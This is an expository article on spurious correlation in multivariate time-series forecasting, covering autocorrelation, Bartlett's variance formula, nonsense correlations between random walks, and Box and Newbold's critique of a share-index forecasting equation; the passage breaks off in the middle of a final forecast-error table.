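# Feedback and multicollinearity in multivariate time-series forecasting: spurious correlations and misspecified models

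## Series, lags and three meanings of "spurious correlation"

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one variable in chronological order, such as a country's quarterly income or the number of large earthquakes each year. Forecasters look for patterns in a series' past values and use them to predict the next ones. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, distinguish univariate forecasting, which uses only the series' own past, from multivariate forecasting, which also uses other series. A multivariate forecast of household consumption, for instance, may use past consumption together with past income, prices and interest rates.

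The extra series add information, but they also move together and affect one another. Many of the correlations among them do not reflect a direct effect of one series on another, and statisticians often call such correlations "spurious". The word has several meanings, and a remedy for one kind of spurious correlation can be useless against another.

### One series and its past

The *lag* between two observations is the number of time steps that separate them. Penn State's *Time Series Basics*, a course text, illustrates this with the yearly number of earthquakes above magnitude 7.0 over 99 years, a series that begins 13, 14, 8, 10, 16. For the third year, the lag-1 value is 14 and the lag-2 value is 13. *Autocorrelation* is the correlation of a series with its own past values. In the earthquake counts it is 0.54 at lag 1, so a year with many earthquakes tends to be followed by another.

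*White noise* is a series of uncorrelated values with constant mean and variance. Successive rolls of a die are an example, since no earlier roll helps to predict the next. White noise is also the raw material of the simplest model with a memory, the first-order autoregressive or *AR(1) process*:

$$x_t = \delta + \phi x_{t-1} + w_t$$

Here $\delta$ is a constant, $\phi$ is the fraction of the previous value that carries over, and $w_t$ is white noise. For the earthquakes, the Penn State text estimates $\delta$ at 9.19 and $\phi$ at 0.54. The second year had 14 earthquakes, so the fitted equation predicts about 16.8 for the third. The actual number was 8. The difference, −8.8, estimates that year's *innovation*, the part of a value that the past of the series does not predict.

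If $\phi$ lies between −1 and 1, the process can be stationary, meaning that its mean, variance and autocorrelations stay the same over time. Its autocorrelation at lag $h$ is then $\phi^h$. The correlation between values five steps apart is 0.03 when $\phi = 0.5$ and 0.77 when $\phi = 0.95$, so the series is more persistent when $\phi$ is closer to one.

When the coefficient on the previous value is exactly one, the process is a *random walk*, the running sum of white noise, which Lancaster University's *Linear models for non-stationary and seasonal time series* writes as $x_t = x_{t-1} + e_t$. A gambler's total winnings from betting on a fair coin follow a random walk. The total has no fixed level to return to, and its variance grows with every toss.

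### Several series together

*Cross-correlation* is the correlation of one series with another at a given lag. Kushnarev, in *Vector Time Series and Spurious Correlation*, defines it at lag $m$ as

$$r_m = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X_t, Y_{t+m})}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(X)\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}}$$

so that a positive $m$ means that $X$ comes first. Hitchcock, in *Forecasting and Time Series*, takes the case of rainfall that affects the growth of pasture two months later. If the rainfall in each month is independent of the rainfall in every other, the true cross-correlation is zero everywhere except at that two-month lag.

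In the pasture example influence runs one way. Income and consumption are different: higher income raises spending, and higher spending raises the incomes of those who sell. OTexts' *Vector autoregressions*, a textbook chapter, gives the Australian stimulus of December 2008 as an instance, when cash payments led to strong retail sales and incomes then rose. This is *feedback*: one series affects another at a later time and is in turn affected by it. A *vector autoregression* (VAR) allows for it by regressing each series on the recent past of all of them. With two series and one lag, the equations are

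$$y_{1,t} = c_1 + \phi_{11}\,y_{1,t-1} + \phi_{12}\,y_{2,t-1} + \varepsilon_{1,t}$$
$$y_{2,t} = c_2 + \phi_{21}\,y_{1,t-1} + \phi_{22}\,y_{2,t-1} + \varepsilon_{2,t}$$

where the two error terms are white noise, though they may correlate with each other at the same moment. If $y_1$ is consumption and $y_2$ is income, $\phi_{12}$ measures the effect of last quarter's income on consumption and $\phi_{21}$ the effect of last quarter's consumption on income. Feedback means that both differ from zero.

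The number of coefficients in a VAR grows quickly. Five series with three lags already need 80, and each one that the forecaster has to estimate adds some error to the forecast. A *dynamic regression* is more economical. It is a single equation for one series, with a separate number of lags for each predictor. Vlachos and Kugiumtzis (2013), in *Backward-in-Time Selection of the Order of Dynamic Regression Prediction Model*, give this example:

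$$y_{1,t+1} = 0.7\,y_{1,t} - 0.2\,y_{1,t-1} + 0.5\,y_{2,t} + e_{t+1}$$

The equation contains the two latest values of the first series but only the latest value of the second. A VAR with two lags would also include $y_{2,t-1}$ and use some of the data to estimate its coefficient, whose true value is zero.

*Collinearity*, or multicollinearity, is strong linear dependence among predictors. Vlachos and Kugiumtzis illustrate it with an extreme case, an AR(1) series with coefficient $\phi$ and an exact copy of it. Giving each series the weight $\phi/2$ produces the same forecast of the next value as giving one $100\phi$ and the other $-99\phi$, so both sets of weights fit equally well, however much data there is. Lags of a single persistent series come close to this case. When $\phi = 0.95$, consecutive values have a correlation of 0.95.

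*Regularization* deals with this by estimating coefficients under a penalty or restriction that adds some bias but lowers variance. Ridge regression, for example, penalizes the sum of squared coefficients. For the two copies, it gives equal coefficients slightly smaller than $\phi/2$ rather than the pair $100\phi$ and $-99\phi$.

*Prewhitening* is a tool for comparing series rather than estimating coefficients. The analyst filters a series to white noise before comparing it with another. For the earthquake counts, this would mean replacing each year's count with its estimated innovation.

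### The claim about feedback and collinearity

A *misspecified model* is one whose variables, lags or error assumptions do not match the process that generated the data. For example, an equation that predicts pasture from last month's rainfall has the wrong lag if rain takes two months to affect pasture growth. The equation is also misspecified if it treats its errors as white noise when each error resembles the one before.

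In the introduction to their paper, Vlachos and Kugiumtzis write that feedback and multicollinearity "create spurious correlations" between the series and spurious autocorrelations within each series, and that misspecified models can result. They cite a 2006 book by Sapsford and Jupp for support and use the point to motivate a new procedure for choosing lags.

The claim is plausible but imprecise. They use "feedback" loosely, to include influence in one direction only. Collinearity between two series is a correlation between them, so it is odd to say that it creates one, though it could distort the coefficients of a regression that contains both. They also leave "spurious" undefined at that point. A later example suggests what they mean by feedback. One series depends on a second series two steps earlier, and the second responded to the first one step before that, so the first series depends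 on its own value three steps earlier. This dependence is real, and is spurious only in the sense that it passes through another series.

### Chance, indirect paths and missing variables

A *chance correlation* is a large sample correlation between series whose true correlation is zero. In an example from Lee and Ogburn's *Network Dependence Can Lead to Spurious Associations and Invalid Inference* (2019), one coin toss determines whether a series $X$ rises or falls throughout, and a second, independent toss does the same for $Y$. Every sample then shows a clear positive or negative association, but over many repetitions the estimates centre on zero. Lee and Ogburn treat this as the distinguishing feature of the problem, whereas an unmeasured common cause pushes the estimates in the same direction every time.

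Forecasters can seldom observe more than one history of a series. A country's income, for example, has only one history, and it may contain a strong correlation that a second history would reverse. Yule's "nonsense-correlations" of 1926 are of this type, including the 0.95 correlation between Church of England marriages and mortality that *On spurious regressions with trending variables* (2016) reproduces. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) proposes the name "coincidental correlation" for the effect of a finite sample, to distinguish it from the effect of a common cause. A predictor that is independent of the target contains no information about it, so including it because of a chance correlation can only add error to the forecasts. Chance can also make a true association look stronger or weaker than it is.

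An *indirect correlation* is a true correlation, one that would remain in an infinitely long sample, at a lag where neither series acts directly on the other. Runge (2013), in *On the graph-theoretical interpretation of Pearson correlations in a multivariate process*, describes two ways it arises. In a chain, $X$ drives $Z$ and $Z$ drives $Y$. With a common driver, $Z$ drives both $X$ and $Y$. In Runge's definition, $X$ acts directly on $Y$ at a given lag if the VAR coefficient for that lag is nonzero in a model that contains the whole system. The cross-correlation at that lag adds up the contributions of every path between the two series, so it can be large even when the coefficient is tiny or zero.

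Indirect correlation also occurs within a single series. An AR(1) process with $\phi = 0.54$ has no lag-2 term in its equation, but its autocorrelation at lag 2 is 0.29 because each value influences the one two steps later through the value in between.

Hitchcock's pasture example shows how this can mislead someone choosing lags. Suppose rainfall is an AR(1) process with $\phi = 0.6$ instead of white noise, but still acts only after two months. Pasture growth now also correlates with rainfall one and three months earlier, at 60 percent of the strength of the two-month correlation, and with rainfall in the current month and four months earlier, at 36 percent. A plot of the cross-correlations has a hump around two months instead of a single spike. Nagarajan (2007), in *Delay estimation in a two-node acyclic network*, warns that cross-correlation can in this way suggest several delays between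 a driver and the series that depends on it. A forecaster who includes all of them adds unnecessary, collinear predictors.

A forecaster may still need an indirect correlation. Under an AR(1) model, last year's earthquake count adds nothing to a prediction of next year's once this year's is known. But a forecast for the year after next has to rely on the correlation at lag 2, because next year's count has not been observed yet.

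In the remaining sense, a regression coefficient is spurious if it appears because the analyst left out another variable. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, defined causality between series in terms of prediction. $Y$ causes $X$ if adding the past of $Y$ to all other available information improves the best prediction of $X$. Feedback is then causality in both directions. Granger recognized that the result depends on which series the analyst includes. If a third series drives both $X$ and $Y$ but is left out of the analysis, "spurious causality" may appear between them.

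One of Granger's examples makes this concrete. Let $A$ be the true driver, and let

$$X_t = A_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad Y_t = A_t + \eta_t$$

so that $Y$ is merely a noisy reading of $A$, with no effect on $X$. For simplicity, let $A$ and both error terms be independent white noise with variance 1. A regression of $X_t$ on $Y_{t-1}$ then has a true coefficient of one half. It is no accident of the sample, and more data will only confirm it. Once $A_{t-1}$ enters the regression, the coefficient on $Y_{t-1}$ falls to zero.

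A missing variable can also produce autocorrelation within one series. *Demand Forecasting of Individual Probability Density Functions with Machine Learning* (2020) uses the term "temporal confounder" for an outside influence that lasts from one day to the next. If a promotion raises a shop's sales on two successive days, those sales correlate even though the first day's sales did not affect the second's.

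Missing variables and indirect correlations overlap, since a common driver is behind both, but they differ in what the analyst can change. In Granger's example, the correlation between $X$ and $Y$ is a property of the process and remains whatever model one fits, whereas the regression coefficient disappears once $A$ is measured and included. Neither refitting the model nor measuring $A$ helps with a chance correlation, because no hidden variable is causing it.

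### Good forecasts and correct effects

Whether a spurious coefficient does harm depends on the purpose of the model. notstatschat's *Generalisability, prediction, and causation* (2021) explains that one chooses a regression for causal inference so that a particular coefficient has the intended meaning, whereas a regression for prediction only has to predict well, whatever its coefficients mean. The post's example is an American car insurer that used good credit scores to find customers who were likely to be cheap to insure, which did not require believing that a good credit score prevents accidents.

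In Granger's example, the variance of the forecast error for $X$ is 2 without any predictor, 1.5 with the "spurious" predictor $Y_{t-1}$, which has no effect on $X$, and 1 with the true driver, $A$. A forecaster should therefore use $Y$ only if $A$ cannot be observed. *Correlation, causation and forecasting*, a textbook section, gives the same advice, using the example of ice-cream sales and drownings at a beach resort. Ice-cream sales can give reasonable forecasts of drownings because both rise on hot days, but a model with temperature and visitor numbers would probably be better.

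A predictive model becomes misleading when someone uses it to ask what would happen if a predictor changed. Closing the ice-cream stands would lower the model's forecast without saving any lives. A VAR can be misused in the same way. MathWorld describes Granger causality as predictive rather than structural, because omitted variables or common drivers can produce it without any direct mechanism. OTexts recommends VARs for forecasting related series but cautions that their coefficients are hard to interpret directly.

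A forecast based on $Y$ also depends on $Y$ continuing to reflect $A$, and it fails without warning if that link breaks. Hendry (2008), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, notes that forecasting theory is reasonably well developed for a model that matches the mechanism generating the data in an unchanging world, but much less so when the two differ and the world changes.

Knowing the right structure does not guarantee the best forecast either, because a forecaster still has to estimate the coefficients. With a short series, estimating a small but real effect may add more error to the forecast than including the effect removes. Vlachos and Kugiumtzis judge their methods by their errors on new data and do not require them to recover the true lags, reasoning that more than one model may be equivalent. By that standard, a misspecified model is a problem only if its forecasts are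 worse.

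## Chance correlations between series that depend on their own past

Forecasters often look for predictors by computing sample correlations, so they need to know how large a correlation chance alone can produce. For $T$ independent pairs of observations on two unrelated variables, the sample correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{T}$. With 100 pairs that is 0.1, and the usual test treats a correlation beyond ±0.196 as significant because chance produces one that large only 5 percent of the time. The test assumes that each pair is independent of the one before it, which is not true of persistent series, and chance correlations between such series can be several times larger than the test allows for.

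### How many independent observations a series contains

An AR(1) series with $\phi = 0.9$ that is well above its mean will probably still be above it several steps later. Its expected distance from the mean takes between six and seven steps to halve, so the series makes only a few long swings in 100 steps. An unrelated series with the same persistence also makes only a few, so the sample correlation between the two depends mostly on whether their swings happen to overlap.

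Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, describe this as a shortage of information. A twenty-first observation of a smooth economic series adds very little to the first twenty because it is so close to the twentieth. Lee and Ogburn's coin-toss series are the extreme case, since each contains the result of only one toss, however long it runs.

The loss can be calculated. Let $x$ and $y$ be independent of each other, each with mean zero and variance one. Their sample correlation is then roughly the average of the products $x_t y_t$, and its variance is

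$$\mathrm{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{s=1}^{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} E[x_s x_t]\,E[y_s y_t]$$

The expectation splits into two factors because the series are independent of each other. Each factor is an autocorrelation at lag $k = s - t$, and $T - |k|$ of the terms have that lag. If the autocorrelations die out well within the sample, the sum becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=-\infty}^{\infty}\rho_x(k)\,\rho_y(k)$$

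where $\rho_x(k)$ and $\rho_y(k)$ are the autocorrelations of the two series. This is the formula that the statistician M. S. Bartlett published in 1935, in the form it takes when the true cross-correlation is zero. *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (2020) sets out a more general version, in which most of the terms disappear under that condition. The same variance applies to the sample cross-correlation at any other lag, apart from the few observations lost by shifting one series against the other.

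For two AR(1) processes, the autocorrelations are $\phi_1^{|k|}$ and $\phi_2^{|k|}$, so the sum is a geometric series:

$$\sum_{k=-\infty}^{\infty}(\phi_1\phi_2)^{|k|} = 1 + \frac{2\phi_1\phi_2}{1-\phi_1\phi_2} = \frac{1+\phi_1\phi_2}{1-\phi_1\phi_2}$$

The variance of the sample correlation is therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{1+\phi_1\phi_2}{1-\phi_1\phi_2}$$

With $\phi_1 = \phi_2 = 0.9$, the second factor is $1.81/0.19$, or about 9.5. For $T = 100$, this raises the standard deviation of the sample correlation from 0.10 to 0.31. The test's limits of ±0.196 are then only 0.64 standard deviations from zero. Under a normal approximation, the sample correlation falls outside them about 53 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent.

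Dividing $T$ by the same factor gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent pairs that would produce equally variable correlations. *Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance* (2024) traces the idea to Bartlett and gives a formula from Quenouille (1947). Here 100 observations have an effective sample size of about 10. *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (Haas, Goswami and von Luxburg, 2022) gives the same factor of 9.53 for $\phi = 0.9$, and 19.51 for $\phi = 0.95$. The table shows the formula's results for two unrelated series with equal $\phi$.

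| $\phi$ of both series | Variance relative to white noise | Effective size of 100 observations | False positives at the 5 percent level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 60 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 4.6 | 22 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 10 | 53% |
| 0.95 | 19.5 | 5 | 66% |

Moderate persistence causes a limited loss of information. If an unrelated series had the same autocorrelation as the earthquake counts, 0.54, the 99 years of data would still be equivalent to about 54 independent pairs. The loss becomes severe when autocorrelation exceeds about 0.8, as it does in many economic series.

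A longer sample does not lower the test's false positive rate. Chance correlations shrink as $T$ grows, but the test's limit shrinks at the same rate, so at $\phi = 0.9$ the false positive rate is about one half with either 100 or 10,000 observations. The forecaster has to correct the limit or collect far more data than the usual rule suggests. At $\phi = 0.95$, matching the precision of 100 independent pairs takes about 1,950 observations, or more than 160 years of monthly data.

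The formula depends on the product of the two coefficients, so the problem arises only when both series are persistent. If either is white noise, the product is zero and the usual variance is correct, however persistent the other series is. This is why analysts prewhiten before looking at cross-correlations.

### Random walks

The approximation fails as $\phi$ approaches one, because the factor grows without limit while a correlation cannot exceed one in size. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, had already studied such cases by experiment. Yule wanted to explain the 0.95 correlation between Church of England marriages and mortality from 1866 to 1911. If the 46 years were independent, the usual standard error would be 0.147, which would put the correlation more than six standard errors from zero, and the odds against chance seemed to be many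 millions to one. Yule rejected the explanation that both series depended on time, because time is not a cause. Yule thought the correlation was "simply a fluke" that would disappear over a much longer period, so the standard error formula had to be very wrong for such data.

Yule first considered two sine waves a quarter of a period apart. Their correlation over a whole period is exactly zero. Over a very short stretch, each wave is nearly a straight line, so the correlation is close to +1 if the two lines slope the same way and close to −1 if they don't. A short sample therefore almost never gives the true value of zero.

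Yule then computed 600 correlations, each from ten observations, for each of three types of unrelated series. For random numbers, the standard deviation of the correlations was 0.32, as theory predicts, and only 4 of the 600 were beyond ±0.8. For random walks, built by adding up numbers on counters drawn from a bag, the standard deviation was 0.51 and 71 were beyond ±0.8. In the third type, both the values and the changes of each series were persistent, as happens when one adds up a random walk. For these series, 349 of the 600 correlations, or 58 percent, were beyond ±0.8, and values near zero were the least common.

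Yule reserved the term "nonsense-correlations" for this last type, and thought that correlations between random walks merely had a larger standard error. Later work showed that the problem is more serious. Johansen (2007), in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, traces the work from Yule through Granger and Newbold to Phillips, who in 1986 derived the distribution that the correlation between two independent random walks approaches as the sample grows. This distribution covers the whole range from −1 to 1 instead of narrowing to zero, according to *Asymptotics of Yule's nonsense correlation for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck paths* (2021).

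The reason is that a random walk has no natural time scale. If one compresses a walk of 10,000 steps to the width of a 100-step walk and rescales its height, the two look alike, with the same proportion of long swings. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so its distribution is nearly the same for both lengths. Yule expected a longer record to remove chance correlations, which is correct for stationary series but not for random walks.

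In *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!* (2017), Ernst, Shepp and Wyner calculated the exact variance of the limiting distribution of the correlation as a double integral, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.49. In their simulation of walks with 10,000 steps, the middle 95 percent of correlations ran from −0.83 to 0.83. With 10,000 independent observations, the range would be about ±0.02.

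The usual test becomes worse as the data accumulate. Its statistic is

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{T-2}{1-r^2}}$$

and because $r$ does not shrink, $t$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. A correlation of 0.5 gives a $t$ of 4 with 50 observations and of 41 with 5,000. Phillips proved this divergence, which means that with enough data the test will find a relationship between almost any two unrelated random walks.

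For $\phi$ below one, the sample correlation converges to zero. Ernst and Huang (2025), in *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation*, derived its exact moments for two independent AR(1) series of any length and proved that the correlation, multiplied by $\sqrt{T}$, approaches a normal distribution. For $\phi = 0.1$, the variance multiplied by $T$ is 1.123 with ten observations and falls towards 1.020, the value from Bartlett's formula. Most of the difference at ten observations comes from the small sample, since data without persistence would already give 1.111. The paper's worked examples cover only weak persistence, and it leaves open the case in which $\phi$ approaches one as the sample grows.

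A series with $\phi = 0.99$ behaves much like a random walk over 100 observations, and the large-sample formula is unreliable for such series. Granger and Newbold applied the formula to twenty observations with $\phi = 0.9$ and obtained an average squared correlation of 0.47. This must be too high, because it is about twice the value for random walks, which are more persistent. The formula assumes that the autocorrelations die out well within the sample, but the effective sample size in their example is only about two.

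### Rank and distance correlations

Two papers from November 2026 show that several common alternatives to the ordinary correlation have the same problem. A different measure might be expected to help because the ordinary correlation measures only linear association and is sensitive to extreme values, and the variance of a random walk grows over time.

Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, studied two measures that use only the order of the values. Spearman's correlation replaces each value with its rank. Kendall's compares every pair of dates and counts how often the two series moved in the same direction between them. Both still vary widely from sample to sample, however long the walks are, with limiting variances of 0.222 for Spearman's and 0.108 for Kendall's, compared with 0.241 for the ordinary correlation. Kendall's smaller variance does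 not prevent false positives, because its usual significance threshold is smaller too. With 2,000 observations, the standard 5 percent tests gave false positives in about 94 percent of cases for both measures, whether the steps of the walks were normal, heavy-tailed or skewed.

Xie and Zhu also simulated significance thresholds for random walks. With 2,000 observations, a Spearman correlation has to exceed 0.81, and a Kendall correlation 0.60, to be significant at the 5 percent level. Using these thresholds brought the false positive rate back to about 5 percent, but the corrected test can miss real dependence. If the steps of one walk are a U-shaped function of the steps of the other, then in large samples the test detects the relationship no more often than it gives a false alarm.

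Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, studied distance correlation, which compares how far apart the values at two dates are in one series with how far apart they are in the other. Its true value is zero only if the variables are independent. In 2,000 simulated pairs of unrelated random walks, each with 5,000 observations, the average distance correlation was 0.50, and 82 percent of the pairs exceeded 0.3. For the steps of the same walks, the average was 0.025. In any random walk, values tend to be similar at dates close in time and different at distant dates. Two unrelated walks share this pattern, which contributes to their distance correlation.

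A permutation test does not solve the problem either. It shuffles the dates of one series many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a test statistic as large as the original. Zhu and Xie found that, at the 5 percent level, the test wrongly rejected independence in 94 percent of simulations with 100 observations and in all 300 simulations with 500 observations. Shuffling destroys the persistence of the series, so the test compares the data with series that have none. Haas and colleagues also object to the reshuffling methods common in climate research, and propose simulating new series that keep the original structure.

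### Regressions on unrelated random walks

Granger and Newbold drew economists' attention to the problem with two small simulations. In the first, they generated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 observations long, and regressed one walk on the other. A conventional test at the 5 percent level treats the coefficient as significant if its ratio to its standard error exceeds about 2. The ratio exceeded 2 in 77 of the 100 regressions and averaged 4.5, compared with about 0.8 expected when observations are independent. They concluded that the ratio would have to reach about 11 for the coefficient to count as significant.

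The second simulation regressed one series on one to five others, all independent of it and of each other. Each series again had 50 observations. Each table entry is the number of regressions, out of 100, in which a joint test at the 5 percent level found a relationship.

| Type of series | 1 predictor | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 76 | 78 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| Random walks plus white noise | 64 | 81 | 82 | 90 | 90 |
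| Changes in random walks | 8 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Changes in random walks plus white noise | 8 | 12 | 7 | 9 | 13 |

Regressions on five irrelevant random walks almost always gave a significant result. The fit also looked good. The average corrected $R^2$, the share of variance a regression explains after adjusting for the number of predictors, rose from 0.26 with one predictor to 0.59 with five. Adding white noise to the walks reduced the problem only slightly.

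The changes in a random walk are white noise, and the test worked correctly on them. This contrast led Granger and Newbold to advise taking differences of persistent series. The changes in the noisy walks gave false positives about twice as often as they should. These changes have an autocorrelation of −1/3 at lag 1, since noise that raises one value also lowers the next change. The product of two negative autocorrelations is positive, so Bartlett's formula gives a variance 1.22 times the usual one. For a single predictor, this implies a false positive rate of about 8 percent, in line with the 8 in 100 that Granger and Newbold found.

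With only 100 regressions in each setting, a figure such as 76 could easily be four or five points off, but the difference between 76 and 5 is not in doubt. The simulations also cover only one series length, and longer walks would have given more false positives because the test statistic grows with the sample size.

### Searching over predictors and lags

The calculations so far mostly assume a single predictor chosen in advance. In practice, forecasters try many predictors and keep the best, which increases the chance of a false result even when the data are white noise. With five unrelated white-noise predictors and separate tests at the 5 percent level, the probability that at least one appears significant is 23 percent. For series with $\phi = 0.9$, each test has a false positive rate of about 53 percent, and the probability of at least one false positive among five predictors is about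 98 percent.

The search also selects the largest correlation, which is the most misleading one. With ten unrelated white-noise predictors and 100 observations, the largest correlation with the target is typically about 0.18. At $\phi = 0.9$ it is a little under 0.6, which most forecasters would take as a sign of a useful predictor.

Searching over lags works differently, because the sample cross-correlations of persistent series at neighbouring lags are themselves related. Extending the derivation of Bartlett's formula to two lags that are $j$ steps apart gives, for two unrelated AR(1) series with the same $\phi$,

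$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_m, r_{m+j}) \approx \phi^{\,j}\left(1 + j\,\frac{1-\phi^2}{1+\phi^2}\right)$$

For $\phi = 0.9$, the correlation between the sample cross-correlations at two lags is 0.99 for adjacent lags, 0.90 for lags five steps apart and 0.71 for lags ten steps apart. Testing twenty lags of one persistent predictor therefore gives only a few separate chances of a false positive, but each has a probability of about one half.

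Because of this relation between lags, two series that happen to correlate strongly at lag 4 will almost certainly do so at lags 3 and 5 as well, and the plot will show a smooth hump. In the pasture example, a real effect of rainfall and the persistence of the rain produced a similar hump. A forecaster cannot tell from the plot whether a hump comes from chance or a real effect, so agreement between neighbouring lags does not confirm that the effect is real. Coen, Gomme and Kendall faced this problem when they looked for series that lead a British share index.

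Climate researchers face the same problem on a much larger scale when they build "climate networks", which link places whose temperature or rainfall records correlate strongly. Haas and colleagues point out that with 10,000 locations, a simple procedure estimates about 100 million correlations, so even a precise estimator will produce some false links. They simulated weather on a sphere, with only nearby places strongly related, and still found links between distant regions.

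These false links tended to come in bundles, because a place that correlates by chance with a distant location usually has neighbours that do too. Haas and colleagues show that bundling does not establish that a link is real when nearby records are strongly correlated, although some researchers had treated it as evidence. They also suspect that some links from the best-connected places in real atmospheric data are false, because those places tend to have autocorrelated records and so more variable estimates.

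### Chance correlation without feedback or collinearity

Persistence in two series is enough to produce spurious correlations between them. Vlachos and Kugiumtzis attributed such correlations to feedback and multicollinearity, but the results above require neither. In the simulations of Yule, Granger and Newbold, and Xie and Zhu, no series affects any other, so there is no feedback. Yule's correlations and the first of Granger and Newbold's simulations involve only two series, so there is a single predictor and no multicollinearity. Feedback can still contribute indirectly, if it makes the series more persistent.

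Yule's marriage and mortality data fit this account. Spanos (2016), in *Revisiting Simpson's Paradox*, removed the trend and the dependence on the past two years from both series, and the correlation fell from 0.95 to 0.003. Almost all of it had come from the slow decline that the two series shared. The 46 years of data show no sign of a link between the year-to-year movements, which are the part of the data closest to independent observations. The two declines could still have had a slow common cause, because removing the trends would also have removed its effect.

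Predictors that are unrelated in the long run can also be nearly collinear in a sample, for the same reason that a predictor can correlate strongly with the target. The smallest eigenvalue of the predictors' correlation matrix measures how close they are to being collinear. For two predictors with a sample correlation of $r$, this eigenvalue is $1 - |r|$, which is one when they are uncorrelated and zero when one is an exact multiple of the other. About 5 percent of pairs of unrelated random walks have a correlation beyond ±0.83, which puts the eigenvalue below 0.17.

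The risk rises quickly with the number of predictors, because 20 predictors form 190 pairs. With 100 observations of white noise, the strongest correlation among the 190 is typically about 0.3. At $\phi = 0.9$ it is roughly 0.8, treating each pair as a sample of about ten independent observations. *On the Impact of Serial Dependence on Penalized Regression Methods* (2022) reports that, for stationary predictors with little or no long-run correlation, a very small eigenvalue becomes more likely the more strongly the predictors depend on their own past. *ARMAr-LASSO* (2024) reports that the problem is worst with many predictors and few observations, and that it can make the LASSO, a form of regularization that sets many coefficients to zero, give misleading results.

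This kind of collinearity arises by chance in the sample rather than from the process that generated the data, so the forecaster has no reason to expect two predictors that moved together in the fitting period to keep doing so in the forecast period.

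## How a wrong error assumption turns chance correlations into a forecasting model

In 1969 Coen, Gomme and Kendall published an equation for forecasting the *Financial Times* ordinary share index. Its predictors appeared highly significant. In *Some Comments on a Paper of Coen, Gomme and Kendall*, Box and Newbold (1971) re-estimated the equation with a less restrictive assumption about its errors, and nearly all the evidence for the predictors disappeared.

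### The share-index equation

The data were quarterly, with 51 observations of each series. Coen, Gomme and Kendall removed a straight-line trend from each series and plotted the cross-correlations between the share index and its possible predictors. For British car production the plot was smooth, with a fairly large value near a lag of five or six quarters. They then put several lags close to the peak into a regression and used a stepwise program, which keeps or drops predictors according to their significance, to choose among them. One of the resulting equations was

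$$y_t = \alpha + \beta_0 t + \beta_1 x_{1,t-6} + \beta_2 x_{2,t-7} + n_t$$

where $y$ is the share index, $x_1$ is car production six quarters earlier, $x_2$ is a commodity price index seven quarters earlier and $n_t$ is the error. The t-statistics, the ratios of the coefficients to their standard errors, were 14.1 for car production and −9.9 for commodity prices, far beyond the usual threshold of about 2. The equation was also convenient, because it could forecast six quarters ahead from figures already published.

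Coen, Gomme and Kendall worried that removing the trends had created the correlations. To check, they detrended series of random numbers. They concluded that the economic correlations were real because the random series had much more jagged cross-correlation plots than the economic series. But the random numbers were independent from one quarter to the next, so the check ruled out detrending as the cause without accounting for the persistence of the economic series.

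### An error term that can depend on its past

The t-statistics are valid only if $n_t$ is white noise. Box and Newbold instead assumed that

$$n_t - n_{t-1} = a_t - \theta a_{t-1}$$

where $a_t$ is white noise and $\theta$ is a number to estimate from the data. If $\theta = 1$, the errors are white noise, as in the original equation. If $\theta = 0$, they are a random walk, and values in between give a random walk with noise added. The estimate was −0.06 with a standard error of 0.15, so the errors were close to a random walk.

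With this change, the coefficient on car production fell to 1.8 standard errors from zero, and the coefficient on commodity prices fell to 1.0. Box and Newbold got similar results with three other forms of autocorrelated error.

| Assumed errors | Car production | Commodity prices | Residual variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise (original) | 0.00047 (0.00004) | −6.13 (0.62) | 497 |
| Random walk plus noise | 0.00016 (0.00009) | −1.16 (1.18) | 321 |
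| Second-order autoregressive | 0.00017 (0.00009) | −1.76 (1.22) | 299 |
| AR(1) | 0.00018 (0.00009) | −1.87 (1.18) | 298 |
| Random walk | 0.00017 (0.00008) | −1.27 (1.17) | 315 |

All four alternatives fit much better than the original equation. The car production coefficient is about two standard errors from zero in all of them, which would be borderline evidence if Coen, Gomme and Kendall had chosen the lag in advance. But they chose that lag because the correlation there was high, so the usual threshold is too lenient. Box and Newbold saw no real evidence of a relationship and little reason to doubt that the index was a random walk.

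### Ten unrelated pairs

To test whether the original procedure would find relationships between unrelated series, Box and Newbold applied it to five independent random walks of 50 steps each, built from a table of random numbers. They detrended the walks, then for each of the ten pairs found the lag with the largest cross-correlation and ran a regression at that lag. These cross-correlations were between 0.35 and 0.79 in absolute value, and all ten regressions were significant at the 5 percent level.

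The plots were as smooth as those of the economic series, because the sample cross-correlations of persistent series change little from one lag to the next. Box and Newbold showed that the cross-covariances of random walks behave approximately like white noise summed twice. Bartlett's formula explains the size of the correlations. Box and Newbold thought that the published standard errors could easily be too small by a factor of ten.

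Coen, Gomme and Kendall did much of their early work by drawing the series on transparencies and sliding one over another until they matched. Two of the random walks also matched convincingly when plotted five steps apart. An analyst using this method can adjust the level, scale, trend and lag of a series before comparing it with another, so only a few broad bumps have to line up.

Another warning in the original data was that the cross-correlations between car production and the share index were even larger when share prices moved first. By the same reasoning, share prices should have forecast car production.

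### Forecasts against a no-change rule

If the index is a random walk, the best forecast for any future quarter is its latest value. Box and Newbold compared this no-change forecast with the equation's forecasts, using each quarter from the last of 1963 to the third of 1967 as a starting point. The table gives the mean squared errors.

| Quarters ahead | Number of forecasts | Share-index equation | No change |
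|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 969 | 386 |
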